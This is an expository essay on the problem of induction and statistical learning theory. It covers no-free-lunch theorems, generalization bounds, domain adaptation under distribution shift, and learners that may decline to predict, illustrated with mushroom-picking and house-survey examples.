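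A statistician who treats cases as exchangeable assumes that their order carries no information, so it doesn't matter when each case occurred. In *Learning and Projectibility*, Patrick Suppes thinks this assumption is a poor one for an animal in the wild, which needs what it has learned to be flexible enough for a changing environment. He counts a strong assumption of exchangeability against a model of learning.

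### What a thousand test cases guarantee

If someone is prepared to assume that the distribution will stay the same, mathematics can take over from philosophy. Suppose that a rule has a true accuracy a over some distribution, and that a tester draws n i.i.d. cases from it and measures an accuracy of â. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance that the two differ by t or more:

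P(|â − a| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

With n = 1,000 and t = 0.043, the right-hand side comes to just under 5%. So if a rule gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its true accuracy is between about 85.7% and 94.3%. The tester doesn't need to know anything about the distribution or how the rule works. Using ten times as many cases only reduces the margin from 4.3 points to about 1.4.

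The tester must also have settled on the rule before looking at the test cases. If the picker tries out many rules on the same mushrooms and keeps the best, its record will flatter it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, use a version of the bound that allows for this. For H candidate rules, with probability at least 1 − δ,

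true error ≤ measured error + √((ln H + ln 1/δ) / 2n)

For 100 mushrooms and 95% confidence, the last term is about 12 points if the picker considered only colour and about 22 points if colour was the best of 1,000 candidates. Because the term depends on the logarithm of H, a large test set can keep it small even when there are very many candidates. Goldblum and colleagues consider someone choosing among 100 million models with 20,000 test cases. They put the gap between measured and true error at less than 3.4 points, with more than 99% probability, though their own formula gives 2.4.

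All these figures describe the distribution that supplied the test cases. The picker could examine 1,000 mushrooms in the first wood, find that colour is right for 900, and then see its accuracy fall to 10% in the second wood, without contradicting Hoeffding's result. The odd rule from the beginning of this section, which reverses colour in every other wood, would pass the same test with the same score and margin of error. Testing more mushrooms in the first wood would measure the accuracy of both rules more precisely but would never distinguish them. Strevens, writing about Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni's book on learning theory, notes that to suppose such a statistical regularity exists is already to suppose a kind of uniformity in nature.

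Leslie Valiant, whose 1984 definition of learning founded much of the modern theory, calls a learner "probably approximately correct" if it is likely to reach a low error rate with a limited number of examples and a limited amount of computation. These limits are needed because, as Valiant (2013) writes in *Probably Approximately Correct*, organisms can't spend so long computing that they die before they finish. He thinks this kind of induction can explain how children learn words and how species adapt, but only under two conditions.

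The first condition is that the context stays the same. "If the world suddenly changes", Valiant writes, nobody should expect or require the learner to generalize well. The second is that the world contains a regularity the learner can find. Valiant describes the regularities that learning needs as "weak" and hidden among a great many complexities. For example, a neighbour who intercepts the encrypted messages from your home computer receives plenty of information that in principle reveals what you are doing. If the encryption is good, no practical amount of computing will extract it, so the regularity isn't learnable even though the context never changes.

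In late 2008, Queen Elizabeth II asked a group of academics why nobody had predicted the financial crisis. Valiant applies the distinction to her question. Perhaps the world was changing so randomly that the past contained no reliable information about what was coming. Perhaps the information was there but too complex for anyone to extract. Or perhaps forecasters could have predicted the crisis but used the wrong methods or data. They made a mistake only in the last case, and the failed forecasts alone don't show which case it was.

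### Counting the possibilities

Valiant's conditions do not explain how a learner could know in advance which kind of regularity to look for. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved theorems about learners that have only their data. Schaffer called his a "conservation law for generalization performance", and Wolpert's became known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the idea with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose you have tried six kinds. The other two could turn out in four ways. Whatever you predict for them, you are completely right in one case, half right in two, and completely wrong in one. On average across the four cases, half your predictions are right, and the same is true for someone who predicts the opposite.

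The general proof, which Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give in a simple form, is hardly longer. Think of a function as a table with n rows, one for each input, and suppose that each row can hold any of k answers. There are kⁿ ways to fill in the table. Once a learner has seen m of the rows, n − m are still blank, and there are

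kⁿ⁻ᵐ

ways to fill those in. Now pick one blank row and write any answer in it. The remaining n − m − 1 rows can still hold anything, so the number of complete tables with that answer in that row is

kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹

This number is the same whichever answer you wrote, so among all the functions that fit the data, each possible answer to an unseen case is equally common. If all the functions are equally likely, a learner who has studied the data carefully will do no better on unseen cases than one who guesses.

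In the main example, the inputs and answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and has to say where 0 goes. Almost everyone says 0. But 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit those three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers, with about 15 quintillion giving each one.

One of those functions is f₁(x) = x, the one we all thought of. Another is

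f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

where we divide the result by 19 and keep the remainder. The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ agrees with f₁ on everything the learner has seen, but it sends 0 to 9. This is grue again, in arithmetic.

Family size does not give a reason to prefer the straight line to f₂, because f₂ belongs to a small family as well as a large one. Someone trained in learning theory might point to the large one, the 130,321 cubic formulas of this type, which can fit any three points. There are only 361 straight lines, so it would be something of a coincidence for one to pass through all three. That argument is reasonable, and it also underlies the ln H in the error bound. But f₂ is also one of the 361 formulas that begin x³ − 4x² and then add any multiple of x and any constant. In either family of 361, two points are enough to pick out one member, and if the third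 answer were random, that member would fit it by luck one time in 19.

The second family looks like cheating because the three researchers built it around the data. They admit this, but ask why it feels tailored when the family of straight lines does not. If someone had started with the second family, the data would have supported f₂ exactly as well as they support f₁. A low power of x is also not a mark of simplicity in general. The function that maps the numbers 0 through 9 to 0 and the numbers 10 through 18 to 10 is very easy to describe, but straight lines fit it very poorly.

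Hoeffding's bound still holds here. If somebody filled in the whole table at random, a rule fixed beforehand would be right about one time in 19, and a test on enough random cases would give about that score. The bound lets us find out how good a rule is on a given distribution, but it doesn't help us find a good one. Learning theorists distinguish overfitting, in which a rule does much better on its training examples than on fresh ones, from underfitting, in which it does badly even on the training examples. A learner can avoid overfitting by choosing from a small family of rules, and underfitting by choosing from a huge one. To avoid both, it needs a small family that happens to contain a rule close to the truth.

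### Learning from earlier problems

Ebtekar and colleagues use the same counting argument to show that we cannot learn from experience, such as the past success of straight lines, which families tend to contain the truth.

Suppose a learner faces a series of problems, each with its own function from the 19 inputs to the 19 answers, and make the generous assumption that it sees the complete function after each problem. There are 19¹⁹ such functions, about two septillion. If we number the functions, the series becomes a single large problem in which the input is a problem's place in the series and the answer is the number of its function. The theorem applies to this large problem as it did to the small one. However many functions the learner has seen, each of the 19¹⁹ comes next in equally many of the possible continuations. Even if the first hundred functions were all straight lines, a straight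 line would come next in only 361 in two septillion of the possible continuations.

Goodman's entrenched vocabulary is a bias that people acquired in this way, and so is an engineer's preference for a type of model because it worked on the last ten projects. Neither bias is foolish, but when we justify a bias by its past successes, we rely on a further bias, the expectation that biases that have worked will keep working.

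The corollary applies to evolution as well. If our ancestors had started out knowing nothing, natural selection could not have taught them which patterns to expect. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an infinite population of creatures, each with genes that encode some function from the 19 inputs to the 19 answers. The creatures receive one input each day, and only those that answer with the same number survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so all the survivors are right about those three numbers. On the fourth day they receive a new input. If the original population contained every function in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 answers correctly, which is no better than chance.

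The authors suggest that real populations do better because they never contained every function in equal proportions. Molecules form simple mechanisms more readily than complicated ones, so creatures that compute something like f₁ would have been common from the start. On this account, evolution began with an unlearned bias. The authors also propose giving learners an initial bias, toward short programs, and defend this choice with a theorem about regret.

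### The friendly sequences

In 2015 Roger White tried to show that counting the possible sequences favors induction. He asks us to imagine being apprentice demons who must construct a sequence of 0s and 1s on which an inductive reasoner will do badly. This is surprisingly hard. On a sequence such as 000000… or 010101…, the reasoner soon sees the pattern and predicts well. A sequence with no pattern doesn't hurt her much, because she sees nothing to project and makes no predictions. We have to build up a pattern and then break it, as in 0000111100001111…, but if we keep doing this she will notice that too. White concludes that far more sequences are friendly to induction than unfriendly, so if we have no reason to think any sequence more likely than another, we should expect induction to be reliable.

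In *Fool Me Once*, Barnett and Li reply to White with the example of a casino. The roulette wheel is half red and half black, so all sequences of colours are equally likely, and bets on either colour pay even money. If White were right, a gambler who used induction should expect to make money. But she can't expect to, because at any point in the game there are exactly as many ways for the sequence to continue with red as with black.

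Barnett and Li think White has noticed a real feature of induction, which they call shyness, but that his argument goes wrong because a completely stupid method can be shy too. A shy method makes fewer predictions after it has failed and more after it has succeeded. Their example is to predict 0 until a 1 appears and then make no more predictions. No demon can make this method wrong more than once, and it is right every time on a long run of 0s. But half of all sequences begin with a 1, and on those its only prediction is wrong.

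Gerhard Schurz (2019), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, works out what equal weights imply for any method. He first considers methods that always predict either 0 or 1. Because such a method's predictions depend only on what has happened so far, exactly one sequence produces any given pattern of successes and failures, such as right, wrong, right, right. The number of sequences on which the method is right three times in four therefore equals the number of ways to arrange three successes and one failure. The same is true of every method of this type, so induction has as many great successes and as many bad failures as counter-induction.

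Schurz gives an abstention half a point, the same as a random guess earns on average. When methods may abstain, they can differ in their number of triumphs but still have the same average score. The table gives the scores of four methods on all 16 sequences of four symbols. The first two methods abstain when 0s and 1s have appeared equally often, and the third is Barnett and Li's.

| Points out of 4 | Predict the commoner symbol | Predict the rarer symbol | Predict 0 until a 1 appears | Always predict 0 |
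|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average score** | **2** | **2** | **2** | **2** |

White was right that it is hard to make induction fail badly. The method that predicts the more common symbol scores between 1 and 3.5, while its opposite scores between 0.5 and 3. These differences cancel out exactly. One version of White's claim is about the number of sequences on which *some* inductive method from a certain family succeeds. Schurz suspects that this version is false but couldn't prove it. Even if it were true, it would be of little use, because different inductive methods succeed on different sequences and nobody can follow all of them at once.

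Schurz also explains why giving equal weight to every infinite sequence undermines induction. Someone who does so is certain in advance that the frequency of 1s will settle at one half and that no computer program could generate the sequence, which makes her as dogmatic as anyone can be. If she instead gave equal weight to every possible limiting *frequency*, then after k 1s in n cases she would expect another 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), a rule that goes back to Laplace. After three 1s in a row, she would expect a fourth with probability 4/5, whereas with equal weights for sequences the probability would always be 1/2. Both weightings are impartial, and Schurz sees no objective reason to prefer either, so he sees no hope of justifying induction by appealing to impartiality. He turns instead to meta-induction, over which he and Wolpert have since disagreed.

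### Rejecting the weights

The counting is not in dispute, but it only shows that all learners are equally good on average if all functions are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald question that assumption. Equal weights imply that unseen cases have nothing to do with seen ones, which makes learning impossible, so it is no surprise that no learner is better than any other. Wolpert argued that the burden of proof lies with the people who use a learning algorithm, and that they have no formal justification for using it unless they can show that the true weights favour it. Several of his critics accepted this and replied that our world evidently does have regularities. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think these critics gave in too easily, because Wolpert had offered no good reason for his weights either, and it isn't clear what it would mean for the universe to assign probabilities to learning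 problems at all.

They keep a weaker theorem that needs no weights. For any learner that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well, so every such learner must have an inductive bias. But they argue that most standard methods take two inputs, data and a model, where the model is a set of candidate rules, or a set of probabilities, that the user has chosen. The user is responsible for putting local knowledge into the model. The method should then do as well as possible with that model, and mathematicians can prove that some methods do this and others don't.

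In cross-validation, someone holds back part of the data, tests several candidates on it and keeps the one that does best. Wolpert had pointed out that, on average over all functions, this is no better than *anti*-cross-validation, which keeps the candidate that does worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the comparison misleading. If the picker's model consists of "go by colour" and "go by gills", and she draws enough mushrooms from one wood, keeping the rule with the better record will very probably give her the better rule for that wood, while keeping the other will very probably give her the worse one. This gives her a reason to prefer cross-validation that doesn't depend on how favourable the universe is to learning.

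I think this is the right account of what learning theory justifies. It is modest, and the justification is openly presented as relative to the model. If neither colour nor gills were any use, cross-validation would still select whichever predicted better on the examples. Because the guarantee assumes that the data come from one distribution, it gives the picker excellent grounds for choosing colour in the first wood but none for continuing to rely on it after she leaves.

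Goldblum and colleagues reject the weights for a different reason, which is that real data look nothing like a random draw from all possible data. They measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. A string of a million 0s has a very short program. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. The chance that any program is at least 11 bits shorter than a random string it produces is less than one in a thousand. So if the answers in a data set were random, nobody should be able to compress them by much.

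Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on a range of data sets, including tables and pictures, and used each network to compress the answers. Even with the space needed to store the network included, most of the compressed files were far smaller than the originals. This rules out, with very high confidence, the idea that those answers were random. In another experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into a picture, with one pixel for each column. They gave the pictures to a type of network designed for photographs, in which neighbouring pixels belong together. The network still predicted well, although the arrangement of the pixels in these pictures had no meaning. They attribute this almost entirely to a tendency towards simplicity that the networks and the data share.

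They found a similar preference in language models. GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that required longer formulas. Even untrained versions of GPT-2, with random parameters, produced repetitive strings more often than expected by chance. In *No free lunch versus Occam's Razor in supervised learning*, Lattimore and Hutter had already argued on theoretical grounds that a single bias of this kind would work for all interesting problems.

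Goldblum and colleagues argue convincingly against a common use of the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that every new problem needs its own specially designed learner. Their evidence helps less with Hume's problem, because it all comes from data already collected. Concluding that the next data set will also be compressible means projecting a regularity from past data sets to future ones, and the corollary about earlier problems applies to that step as much as to any other. Simplicity also depends on language. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that the length of a description varies with the language we write it in, and that a suitable language can turn almost any preference into a preference for simplicity. In a language with short words for "grue" and "bleen", the shortest description of the world's emeralds would be different.

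A preference for simplicity gives a picker who is about to change woods good reason to reject the odd rule that reverses colour at the edge of the first wood, even though that rule would have served her well. But it doesn't help her choose between "go by colour" and "go by gills", because both rules are short, and colour worked better in the first wood.

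## 2000 to 2026: what can be proved when the test data come from another distribution

The picker can't tell from her records of the first wood whether colour or gills will remain a reliable guide. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out what they can guarantee for a learner with slightly more information. In most of their results, the learner has examples with answers from the training distribution and inputs without answers from the deployment distribution. The picker is in this position when she has looked at the mushrooms in the second wood but hasn't eaten any.

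### Weighting the examples

Suppose a hospital develops a diagnostic test on patients of whom 90% are young and 10% are old, and then uses it in a town where half the patients are old. The test is wrong for 5% of the young and 20% of the old in both places, and only the mix of ages differs, so this is a covariate shift. The expected error rises from 6.5% to 12.5%:

training: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

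deployment: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%

The hospital can work out the second figure from its own records if it knows the new mix of ages. It gives each patient a weight equal to

w(x) = P(x) in deployment / P(x) in training

which is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for the young and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the old. The weighted average of the errors is then 12.5%. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

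Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now depends on a tenth of the patients. A common rule of thumb estimates how many ordinary examples the weighted ones are worth by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. By that rule, 1,000 weighted examples are worth about 360 ordinary ones. If only 1% of the training patients had been old, each old patient would have a weight of 50, and 1,000 examples would be worth about 40.

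Weights can also change which rule a learner prefers. Suppose a second test is wrong for 10% of patients of any age. Its error rate is higher than the first test's in the unweighted records (10% against 6.5%) but lower in the weighted ones (10% against 12.5%). Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when weighting helps in fitting a model. If the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of it matches the true relation between input and answer, then with enough data the best weight is the ratio above. With a moderate number of examples, the best weights are between that ratio and equal weights. If some setting does match the truth, equal weights are best. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3* of a course on transfer learning, explains that the true relation gives the best predictions for each input separately,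 so it is best for any mix of inputs, and unequal weights only waste data.

If some of the town's patients are over 90 and none of the hospital's were, the formula divides by zero. No weight on younger patients can make up for the missing ones. Importance weighting requires that whatever can occur in deployment can also occur in training, which Tasche calls a rather strong assumption. If the hospital assumes that patients of 95 are like patients of 85, it is extending a regularity to ages for which it has no data, and the weights provide no evidence that the regularity holds there.

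Weighting also relies on the shift being a covariate shift, and the mushroom picker's is not. Colour and gills give different predictions for 26% of mushrooms in the first wood and 74% in the second. If she weights her old records to match the second wood, she will estimate that colour is right for about 77% of the new mushrooms and gills for 48%. The true figures are 10% and 80%. Weighting almost triples colour's apparent lead over gills, which was 10 points in the unweighted records.

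### A bound with three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that requires neither covariate shift nor training data everywhere. It covers any rule h that a learner might choose from a family H, such as all the spam filters of a certain type:

deployment error of h ≤ training error of h + ½d + λ

The training error is the part a learner can reduce by studying its examples.

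The distance d measures how different the training and deployment inputs are by how often rules in this family disagree on them. Two rules may disagree more often in training than in deployment, or less often. The distance is twice the largest gap between those two frequencies for any pair of rules in the family, so ½d is the largest gap. A change in the inputs that doesn't affect how often rules in the family disagree adds nothing to d.

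The last term, λ, is the lowest joint error of any single rule in the family, where joint error is the rule's training error plus its deployment error. When a company trains a spam filter on its current users' mail and then installs it for a new user, λ is small if some filter in the family would work well for both the current users and the new one.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule with the smallest joint error. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree at most ½d more often in deployment than in training. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The deployment error of h is therefore at most its training error, plus ½d, plus the training and deployment errors of h*, which sum to λ.

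A learner can estimate the distance d without any answers from deployment, by training a classifier to tell which of the two distributions an input came from. The distance is zero if the best classifier of the right type does no better than chance. Finding the best classifier takes too much computation for most families, so people use a good one instead. Estimating λ does require answers from deployment.

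If the picker considers only "go by colour" and "go by gills", half the distance between the two woods is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. For colour, the two terms she can measure add up to 0.10 + 0.48 = 0.58. Gills are wrong for 20% of mushrooms in each wood, so λ is 0.40, and the bound on colour's error in the second wood is 98%. Its actual error there is 90%. The bound for gills is 108%, which gives no information about a rule that is right 80% of the time. If the second wood is instead the one from the previous sections where colour lasts and gills fail, the measurable terms for colour are again 0.58, but λ is 0.20, and colour's actual error is only 10%. The bound is correct in both cases, but she can't use it to tell them apart.

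### Two sides of a street

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that even a cleverer learner can't do without any one of these terms, even when the shift is known to be a covariate shift. One of the paper's examples uses points on a line, and house numbers on a street give the same result.

A surveyor wants to predict which houses on a street are damp. The street has n even-numbered houses on one side and n odd-numbered houses on the other. Her training cases come from the even side, where every house is dry, but she will deploy her rule on the odd side, where every house is damp. She chooses from a family of simple rules, each predicting that houses numbered below some t are damp and the rest are dry.

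This is a covariate shift, because a house with a given number has the same answer whenever it comes up. The inputs are also nearly identical as far as her rules can tell. Two of these rules disagree about one unbroken stretch of the street, and any such stretch contains at most one more house from one side than from the other. The frequencies therefore differ by at most 1/n, and

d = 2/n

The best joint error is another matter. A rule that predicts damp for house 1 alone is right about every even house and one odd house. Raising t to include another damp house means including a dry one as well, so no rule does better than

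λ = 1 − 1/n

The paper's constants differ slightly but lead to the same conclusion. With 100 houses on each side, d is 0.02 and λ is 0.99. A rule that fits the training data perfectly is wrong about at least 99 of the 100 odd houses. For the rule that every house is dry, the bound is 0 + 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, which equals its deployment error, so nobody can tighten the bound for all cases.

A better family of rules would not help the surveyor. Suppose there is a second street that is the same except that the odd houses are dry too. On both streets she knows that the even houses are dry, and she has the numbers of the odd houses but not whether they are dry. Any method therefore gives her the same predictions on both streets, and each prediction about an odd house is right on exactly one of them. Her error rates on the odd houses of the two streets add up to 100%, so on one street she is wrong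 at least half the time. More data of the same kind makes no difference, but if these are the only two possibilities, she could find out which street she is on by checking one odd house.

In Goodman's emerald example, the dates before and after t correspond to the two sides of the street. When there are very many possible inputs, the same one rarely turns up twice, so almost any behaviour of the answers is consistent with covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the assumption is "in a sense irrelevant in this setting". A small distance and a small λ together are enough for learning, with or without covariate shift, but either one alone is not enough, even with covariate shift.

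That conclusion holds only if the surveyor knows nothing else. If she had known that the odd side backs onto a river, she would not have trusted the even side.

### When weighting does harm

The street example has a small distance and a large λ. To show that the distance must be small as well as λ, the same paper describes two problems that look identical to the learner, and weighting prevents failure in one but causes it in the other.

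On a longer street, 85% of the surveyor's training cases come from the first stretch, where all the houses are damp. Another 10% come from the second stretch, where all are dry. The last 5% come from even-numbered houses at the far end, which are damp. In deployment she will see only odd-numbered houses at the far end. She still uses rules that predict damp below some house number and dry above it.

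Without weights, her best rule puts the boundary at the end of the first stretch. It is wrong for 5% of her training cases and predicts that every deployment house is dry. If she weights her cases to match how the deployment houses are spread along the street, all the weight falls on the even houses at the far end. Those are damp, so she now predicts that every deployment house is damp.

| | Error without weights | Error with weights | Best joint error λ |
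|---|---|---|---|
| The odd houses at the far end are damp | 100% | 0% | 0.10 |
| The odd houses at the far end are dry | 0% | 100% | 0.05 |

Both rows are covariate shifts with a small λ. Half the distance is 0.95, because the far end supplies 5% of the training cases and all the deployment cases. She has the same data in both rows, so she can't tell whether to use the weights. Most people would use them, reasoning that houses are usually like the ones across the road. That is a sensible inductive bias, but it is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from covariate shift.

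A large distance doesn't always lead to a large error, however. Feng and Tian (2024) give an example in *Lecture 2* of the same course that amounts to training on houses 1 to 200 and deploying on houses 1 to 100. Suppose the houses up to number 50 are damp and the rest are dry. Half the distance is 0.5, so for a rule with a training error of 1% the bound is 51%. But each deployment house comes up only twice as often as it did in training, so the rule's deployment error is at most 2%. The distance is the same in both directions, but moving from a wide range of cases to a narrow one is much safer than the reverse. The impossibility theorems prove that the terms are necessary in the worst case, which doesn't make every shift with a large distance dangerous.

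### How many examples a learner may need

The last example works because every deployment input is reasonably common in training. In *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, a talk from 2012, Ben-David measures this with a weight ratio C, the smallest value of an input's training probability divided by its deployment probability. Under covariate shift,

deployment error ≤ training error / C

In the hospital C is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the new error can be at most five times the old one, or 32.5%. This bound is most useful when the training error can be brought close to zero. Ordinary methods can achieve this without deployment data if a small, known family of rules contains one that is perfect in training.

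Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, considered a learner who knows a small family containing a rule that is perfect in deployment instead. This seems more helpful, since deployment is what matters. They also assumed covariate shift and a weight ratio of at least one half, so that there are no gaps in the training data. They found families for which learning is nevertheless hopeless in practice. If there are |X| possible inputs, and the learner is to have an error of at most ε except with probability δ, then the examples from training and deployment together must number at least

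√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|)

There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels. With ε and δ both 0.1, the learner would need about 870 trillion examples. The families in question are among the simplest by the usual measure, and without a shift a modest number of examples would be enough, however many inputs were possible.

Learning is difficult here because up to half of the training cases may be of kinds that never occur in deployment, and the perfect deployment rule may be wrong about those. The learner has to find out which training cases are relevant. If inputs have no structure, it can do so only when the same input turns up more than once. As in the birthday problem, repeats become likely only when the number of examples approaches the square root of the number of possible inputs. More encouragingly, Ben-David and Urner also show that in some settings nearly all the examples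 can be deployment inputs without answers, which are often easy to collect, and the number of answers needed falls back to the ordinary level.

Real inputs usually have structure. Ben-David describes a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each deployment case the answer of the most similar training case. The guarantee assumes that similar inputs mostly have the same answer and that few cases fall near the boundaries between answers. On the surveyor's street, this would rule out a damp side facing a dry one. But when there are many features, the guarantee improves slowly as data are added. With ten features, halving the part of the error that depends on the amount of data takes 2,048 times as many examples.

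### Learners that may decline

All these learners have to make predictions, however unpromising the deployment inputs look. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner refuse. It receives training examples with answers and deployment inputs without them, and either outputs a rule or rejects the whole deployment set. With high probability, it must satisfy two conditions:

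1. Soundness: if it outputs a rule, the rule's deployment error is at most ε.
2. Completeness: if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it outputs a rule.

The second condition stops it from rejecting everything. The simplest version of the definition assumes that one rule from a known family gives the right answers in both distributions, so λ is zero. It assumes nothing about the deployment inputs.

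One way to build such a learner is to have it identify the cases it is unsure about. Suppose the surveyor knows that one boundary separates damp houses from dry ones on the whole street, and her examples include damp houses up to number 400 and dry ones from 404. She is unsure only about houses 401 to 403. If few deployment houses fall in that range, she can go ahead; otherwise she should decline. A more general method compares the averages of the features, and of products of several features, in training and deployment. If they match closely, the learner fits a polynomial to the training answers. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the averages the learner has compared. Polynomials that nearly agree in training therefore also nearly agree in deployment.

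These methods are efficient for several families when the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as the bell-shaped Gaussian. One such family is halfspaces, rules that compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Other families, such as convex regions, are harder. Known methods for ordinary learning of convex regions take time exponential in roughly the square root of the number of features, while any learner that must certify its rule takes time exponential in the number of features.

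Klivans and colleagues proved that if no rule in the family is right in both distributions, the permitted error for any learner of this type must include a multiple of λ. A surveyor who compares the two sides of the first street, stretch by stretch, will find them nearly identical, accept, and be wrong about 99 houses in 100, because the test can detect a change in the inputs but not in the answers. Her result is still within the guarantee, because λ is 0.99.

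Completeness is also a weak requirement because it applies only when the two input distributions are identical. A learner could satisfy it and still reject every deployment set encountered in practice. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) studies "tolerant" learners, which must also accept when the shift is small, and *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks and to predicting quantities.

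Rejecting a whole deployment set because of a few strange cases seems wasteful. In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed learners that decline case by case. These learners may decline only a small share of training cases, and must rarely give a wrong answer to a deployment case that they accept. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved that when learners have to cope with any training distribution, an efficient method for rejecting whole sets yields one for declining single cases, and vice versa, even though the second task looks much more demanding. A learner that rejects a deployment set has in effect told it apart from the training set, so it has at least a slight ability to tell single deployment cases from training cases. The proof applies this ability repeatedly to divide the inputs into regions.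 In some regions, the original learner is willing to output a rule. In others, nearly all the cases come from deployment, so the case-by-case learner declines them. In the rest, nearly all the cases come from training, so mistakes on deployment cases there hardly matter.

Declining case by case was already known to be computationally hard for halfspaces without assumptions about the training inputs, so the equivalence implies that certifying a whole deployment set is hard too. The earlier results therefore needed their convenient training distributions. The researchers also found that if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their answers before it sees the deployment set, it can learn halfspaces efficiently from any training distribution and decline only the cases it should.

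### Agreeing with every good rule

The usual guarantee for learners that may decline is loose when even the best rule in a family makes mistakes. It bounds the deployment error by λ + opt + ε, where opt is the training error of the best rule. With no shift, λ is twice opt, so the bound is three times opt plus ε. If the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, the bound is about 30%, although an ordinary learner would have an error close to 10%.

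Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, replaced this guarantee with a stricter one. The learner may output predictions only if, for every rule f in the family,

disagreement with f in deployment ≤ training error of f + ε

The predictions must therefore nearly always match any rule that was nearly always right in training. The learner can check this without knowing the correct answers in deployment. Let f be the rule with the best joint error. The predictions can be wrong only where f is wrong or where they disagree with f, so their error is at most λ + ε, a bound that no longer includes opt. With no shift, the guarantee in the example falls from about 30% to about 20%. Any efficient method of meeting the condition can also be converted into an ordinary learner with error close to 10%.

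The mushroom picker can apply this condition before she eats anything. Colour was wrong for 10% of the mushrooms in the first wood and gills for 20%, so in the second wood her predictions may disagree with colour about 10% of the time and with gills about 20%. But colour and gills disagree on 74% of the mushrooms there, and each time they do, she has to contradict one of them. The condition allows her to do so for only about 30% of the mushrooms in total, so no set of predictions qualifies and she must decline to predict. In the first wood colour and gills disagree on only 26%, and she could meet the condition by following colour in most of those cases and gills in the others.

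By declining, she avoids the 90% error rate she would have if she relied on colour. She would also decline in the wood where colour is still right 90% of the time, because the disagreement there is also 74%. The condition therefore prevents her from relying on a pattern that has failed, but sometimes makes her give up a pattern that still holds.

The stricter standard is also expensive to meet. Stavropoulos proved that for halfspaces with d features and Gaussian training inputs, the time required is at least

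d^(c/ε)

for some constant c. Halving the margin ε therefore squares this minimum. The proof covers methods that rely on approximate averages over the data, which include most of the techniques people commonly use, such as gradient descent. The best lower bound for the older guarantee had only the logarithm of 1/ε in the exponent, and the fastest known method for the new one has roughly 1/ε² there. The learner may also need more examples than an ordinary one, since it has to establish that the two sets of inputs look alike to every rule in the family as well as find a rule that predicts well.

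## 2008 to 2026: Reichenbach's argument rebuilt as a guarantee about regret

The learners in the last section had to commit before they saw any answers from deployment. Suppose instead that the expert follows the mushroom picker into the second wood and tells her the right answer after every prediction. She still can't know in advance whether colour or gills will predict better there, but she can count how often each has been right. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have worked out how well a learner can do by keeping this kind of record, without assuming anything about where the cases come from. In 2008 the philosopher Gerhard Schurz used their results to rebuild Reichenbach's argument.

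### Mixing methods by their records

Computer scientists call this subject prediction with expert advice. An "expert" is any method whose predictions the learner can see, such as a formula, a doctor or a crystal gazer. In each round, every method predicts the next event with a number between 0 and 1. The learner sees these numbers and makes her own prediction before the event happens. One simple score is 1 minus the distance between prediction and event, so a forecaster who gave rain 0.7 scores 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it doesn't. The learner's regret is the best method's average score so far minus her own.

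Copying whichever method is in the lead can fail badly, as Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*. Suppose there are two methods, "always 0" and "always 1", and the learner has to answer 0 or 1 outright. An adversary who controls the events can make each one the opposite of her answer, so she is never right. But every event agrees with one of the two methods, so one of them must be right at least half the time, and her regret never falls below 50 percentage points. The adversary can defeat any other strategy for choosing between outright answers in the same way.

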